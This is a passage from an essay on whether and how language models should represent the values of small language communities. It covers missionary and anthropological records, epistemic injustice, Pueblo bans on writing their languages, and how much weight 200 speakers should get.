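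A model trained on the older books might describe Iroquois ritual in detail but be unable to describe that argument. Simpson's article is in English too, so a model may well have been trained on both, but a century and a half of books outweighs one article. In this case the values are present, but in the wrong proportions. *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026) concludes from interviews with ten scholars and developers about Serbian that such languages are both underrepresented and misrepresented, which describes this case better than "absent" does.

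Outsiders' records can also contain a community's own account of itself. In field notebooks that researchers deciphered with Claude, the missionary linguist Howard Coate recorded Wororra law as explained by Sam Woolagoodja, a senior Wororra lawman. Woolagoodja's authority on that law matters more than the fact that a missionary wrote it down. The University of Western Australia article describes the material from this period as some of the most detailed documentation of Wororra culture that exists. Aboriginal corporations now use such genealogies and heritage records to work out who may speak for which land.

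Missionary translations are different because their content came from elsewhere. Hutchinson points out that religious texts express culturally important values, that models tend to reproduce the values in their training data, and that translators often hoped to attract converts.

But beliefs that people adopted through conversion are still their own. *Fixing the Books* (Debenport, 2015) describes a New Mexico Pueblo, given the pseudonym San Ramón, where people typically give their religion as "Indian Catholic" or say that they also practise the traditional faith. Many travelled to Rome in 2012 when the Pope canonised Kateri Tekakwitha, whom they call the first Native American saint. A developer who removed Christian text from the training data to recover San Ramón's "real" values would misrepresent the people who live there now.

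Even when people write down their values in English, filters may remove that text from the training data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which block unwanted output once a model is in use. They used Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The systems flagged too many sentences about transgender people, women and Central Americans. The audit did not examine small language communities separately, so it only gives reason to suspect that filters also remove text about them.

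A model can also fail to learn or recall a value that is documented in English. According to New Mexico History's *Jemez Pueblo*, the tribe's traditional law forbids anyone to write its language, Towa, in order to prevent exploitation. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote LLMpedia's encyclopedia article *Towa language* from memory. The article describes Towa's sounds and verbs at length but never mentions this law. It also calls Towa a "Tanoan isolate", which is a contradiction because Tanoan is a language family and an isolate has no known relatives.

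One article by a small model is weak evidence about the best current models. But the missing rule was on English-language websites, so a lack of Towa text can't explain why the model left it out. The survey studies support this, since naming a country usually improved models' answers more than switching to its language did.

Missing languages therefore do not always mean missing values. Training data is most likely to lack the knowledge that a language's speakers share only among themselves, and the many everyday cases that show how they apply a value. Where outsiders have written a lot about the speakers, their values are more likely to be distorted than missing.

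### Hermeneutical injustice

Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly made sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain her reason for leaving in terms the officials recognised, and they turned her down. The phrase "sexual harassment" was not yet in use. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to explain hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents people from understanding or communicating an important part of their experience. Fricker considers the gap unjust if it exists because the people affected had too little part in forming those concepts. A patient with a disease nobody has identified yet also lacks the words to explain it, but through bad luck rather than injustice.

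Helm and colleagues apply this idea to language technology. According to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025), they argue that AI systems tend to be precise in the languages of dominant groups and much less able to represent concepts that matter to marginalised communities. They call this language modelling bias and attribute it to the systems' design. Swahili, for instance, has different words for cooked and uncooked rice. A multilingual dictionary that links every word to an English meaning will merge them, however much Swahili text its builders collect.

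Unlike Wood, who lacked the concept she needed, any Senavi adult can explain the catch rule to a neighbour. The gap is in the software, and it harms people when they have to use the software to reach someone else. Suppose a bank requires people to apply for loans through an AI assistant, and the assistant translates "the share owed to households without a boat" as "charitable donations". The bank may then ask the cooperative to cut its charity. This is close enough to Wood's problem with the benefits office to deserve the same name. If no Senavi person ever had to use the model, the gap would not do them this particular injustice.

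*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* treats the gap between how much a language's speakers use it and how much of it is online as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. This measure leaves out Fricker's question of why the gap exists. It would make Jemez Pueblo, with more than 3,900 members, one of the worst victims in the world, because people there still speak Towa but hardly anyone is allowed to write it. Yet the Pueblo created that gap itself, by law.

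The same paper also uses "testimonial injustice", Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, to describe models mistranslating or downranking what people say in smaller languages. The term fits less well here, because mistranslating a Somali witness is not the same as disbelieving her, though a judge who reads the garbled translation might disbelieve her.

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) identifies a more practical wrong, which it calls hermeneutical access injustice. Speakers of under-represented languages get different information from a model because its developers gave their languages low priority. A mother who asks in Hausa about her child's fever may get a worse answer than one who asks in English. For most people this is probably more urgent than whether the model shares their values. But a developer could fix it completely by making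 the medical answers equally good, without adding Hausa values to the model.

### Three reasons to count a community's values

Suppose a model lacks the Senavi rule that households without a boat choose first from a large catch. Someone might object that the model will harm the Senavi, that it will miss something true about sharing, or that it treats the Senavi unfairly compared with other peoples. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, would judge these objections differently from relativists.

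Harm is the least controversial reason. If an AI system drafts the cooperative's plan for the cold store, a household without a boat may lose income it would have received under the rule. A realist can count that loss without deciding whether the rule is right, and would also count the losses of young boat owners who dislike the rule. The Senavi's values matter here mainly as information about what would help or hurt them. A relativist can agree if the morality she accepts gives weight to strangers' interests, as most moralities do. But she can't say that a society with no such concern is mistaken by its own standards.

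The idea that a tradition is evidence about moral questions fits realism best. Over generations, the Senavi have had to work out how to share food that arrives unpredictably, and they may have noticed something that people with salaries haven't. A small tradition can be valuable evidence if it developed independently. Suppose three traditions each have a 60% chance of being right about some yes-or-no moral question. If they reach their answers independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them:

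0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

If two of the three traditions copied the third, the majority is right only 60% of the time. This is a small case of a theorem by the 18th-century philosopher Condorcet, and it doesn't depend on how many people belong to each tradition. The effect reverses if each tradition has only a 40% chance of being right, because the majority of three independent ones is then right 35.2% of the time. Nobody can measure these percentages without already knowing the moral answers, so a realist has reason to listen to the Senavi but no formula for how far to trust them. Long-standing rules sometimes survive because they suit the people in charge.

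A relativist thinks no moral truth covers both the Senavi and Norwegians, so Senavi tradition helps settle what is right among the Senavi but can't be evidence of what Norwegians ought to do. A relativist should therefore want the model to apply the catch rule when it advises the Senavi cooperative, but has little reason to want the rule to affect advice to a Norwegian fishing village. A realist who found the rule convincing would want it to affect the advice in both cases.

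Fair procedure is a separate reason because it doesn't depend on the result. Even if a model's advice happened to suit the Senavi, they could still object that engineers in California had decided it without them. Many moral realists would accept this, since fairness may be one of the moral facts. Others would say a procedure matters only if it leads to better decisions.

Relativists don't have to favour an equal say for every culture, though people often assume they do. "Every culture deserves an equal say" is itself a moral claim, and on a relativist view it holds only within frameworks that accept it. A relativist could still defend it as a bargain between societies that have to share the same technology, but a people of 3,000 has very little to bargain with.

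### The wish not to be represented

The director of the language programme at San Ramón, whom Debenport calls John, once checked that nobody else was listening, then took *Isleta Paintings* (1962), by the anthropologist Elsie Clews Parsons, from a file cabinet. Its pictures show dozens of ceremonies inside the kiva, a Pueblo's central ritual space, and include words in Pueblo languages. John said that Parsons had apparently bought the pictures from a Pueblo man who was on parole and had little money, and that the artist's family "still catches hell for this".

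A model trained on that book would learn more Pueblo words and more about Pueblo religion. By the argument that leaving out a community's values wrongs that community, this should be an improvement, but John would presumably consider it a further wrong.

San Ramón, which has about 500 people, created an alphabet for its language, Keiwa, in 2003 and began a dictionary. The dictionary's example sentences taught values and proper ways of speaking as well as grammar. Some members feared that fragments of local knowledge would spread out of context, that writing would standardise the language, and that it might damage the religious system. A later tribal administration outlawed literacy in Keiwa, and teaching went back to speech alone. Debenport prints no Keiwa words in either publication.

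Other Pueblos have chosen differently, so a developer could not learn what one Pueblo wants by asking another. San Ildefonso's code lists reading and writing among its goals for teaching Tewa. San Pedro emailed Keiwa words to an outside design firm that was making a children's book, which surprised Debenport.

Simpson calls her own practice ethnographic refusal. At Kahnawake she interviewed a man who had lived there all his life but was not on the membership list. Canadian law used to take Indian status away from Indian women who married non-Indian men, while Indian men who married out kept theirs. The man believed his mother had lost her status this way and later regained it. When Simpson pressed him, he kept answering "no one seems to know". She understood that everyone knew, including him, and that he was asking her to stop. She stopped, and she leaves the details of his situation out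 of the article.

She stops writing when publication would not help Mohawk sovereignty or would reinforce old simplifications about the Iroquois. She acknowledges that some liberal thinkers think this kind of control over knowledge violates shared standards of truth and justice. She replies with the example of Captain Cook, who reported that the Indigenous people of Australia had no form of land tenure. His account supported the legal doctrine that the land belonged to nobody, which the High Court of Australia rejected only in 1992. People who have lost land through outsiders' descriptions have good reason to limit further descriptions.

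In *R Words*, Tuck and Yang make a related complaint about social scientists who act as "voicebox, ventriloquist, interpreter" for colonised people. A chatbot that answers "as a Mohawk elder" speaks for them in the same way to anyone who asks, but unlike an elder, it has no relatives at Kahnawake to object when it goes too far. According to the University of Western Australia article, general-purpose AI also does not account for knowledge restricted to people of a certain gender, age or ceremonial rank. A community might let its initiated members hear a song but still have to keep it out of a public model.

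Some technology researchers now decline, on a community's behalf, to analyse text in its language. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of how technology researchers can help with the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous people, deliberately leaves pages in Indigenous languages unanalysed. This is respectful, but in a dataset the omission looks the same as neglect. Corpus builders could fix this by recording "the community declined" separately from "we found nothing".

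Refusal raises the problem of who decides. San Ramón appoints its leaders instead of electing them, its council is all male, and a few people hold most of the power. In 2007 the Pueblo removed women who had married outsiders, along with their children, from its rolls. Critics say that leaders use such decisions to punish opponents, and many are afraid to protest. A ban on writing might reflect a widely shared wish to protect ceremonies, make criticism harder, or do both.

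This is a good reason to treat ceremonies and complaints differently. A developer should leave out the kiva paintings even if one member wants to publish them. But if a woman who lost her membership writes an essay in English about why the decision was unjust, that essay also expresses values from San Ramón, and the council's wish for privacy is a poor reason to exclude it.

If a community refuses to supply its values, its members' interests still count when a model's advice affects them, just as people who don't vote are still entitled to clean water.

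### How much weight 200 speakers should get

Suppose a developer wants a model's default behaviour to reflect the values of everyone on Earth, and one language has 200 speakers. If every person counts equally, their share is:

200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000025%

If each of the world's 7,000 languages counts equally, it is:

1 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 0.014%

The second figure is about 5,700 times the first. Both rules sound fair when stated briefly, and a developer who says a model "represents all of humanity" could mean either.

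If every person is counted equally, a random sample of a million people worldwide would have only a 2.5% chance of including even one of the 200 speakers. Counting every language equally would instead give each of them 400,000 times as much influence as a speaker of a language with 80 million speakers. A resident of Wyoming has about 66 times as much representation in the US Senate as a resident of California, and many Americans think that is already too much. Counting by language would also give Papua New Guinea, which has about 840 languages and 0.13% of the world's people, 12% of the total weight.

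The result would also depend on how linguists draw boundaries. If they counted Quechua as 46 languages instead of one, its speakers' weight would be about 46 times as large, even though their values hadn't changed. A people that had lost its language would lose its separate weight. Members of San Pedro who speak only English would share one seven-thousandth of the total weight with every other English speaker.

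A compromise is to weight each group by the square root of its size, as the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed for votes in international bodies in 1946. The language with 80 million speakers would then get 632 times the weight of the one with 200, rather than 400,000 times the weight or an equal weight. Penrose chose the square root to equalise each citizen's chance of affecting a vote. His reasoning assumes that people within a country vote independently of one another, which is doubtful for people who share a culture, so for weighting values the square root is mostly a convenient middle option.

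The choice is easier once the developer decides why the values should count. If the reason is people's interests, it is right to count by head and give more weight to those a decision affects more. On a question about who may fish on a Senavi reef, the Senavi would have nearly all the weight, although they are a tiny part of humanity. If the reason is evidence, neither heads nor languages are the right unit. Ten neighbouring languages whose speakers share one tradition should count for little more than one, and a tradition that developed in isolation should count for more than its size suggests. If the reason is fair procedure, the usual solution in politics is to let small groups decide their own affairs and count heads on common ones.

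A chatbot answers one person in one place, so much of what it does needs no global weighting. It can apply the catch rule for the Senavi cooperative and a different rule in Norway. Weighting becomes a problem when a developer must choose one default for everyone, such as whether a model should urge adults to follow their parents' wishes about marriage. Two hundred people could not reasonably expect to change that default for eight billion others, but they could expect the model to ask about their custom before advising them and to follow their wishes about which parts of it the model may repeat to others.
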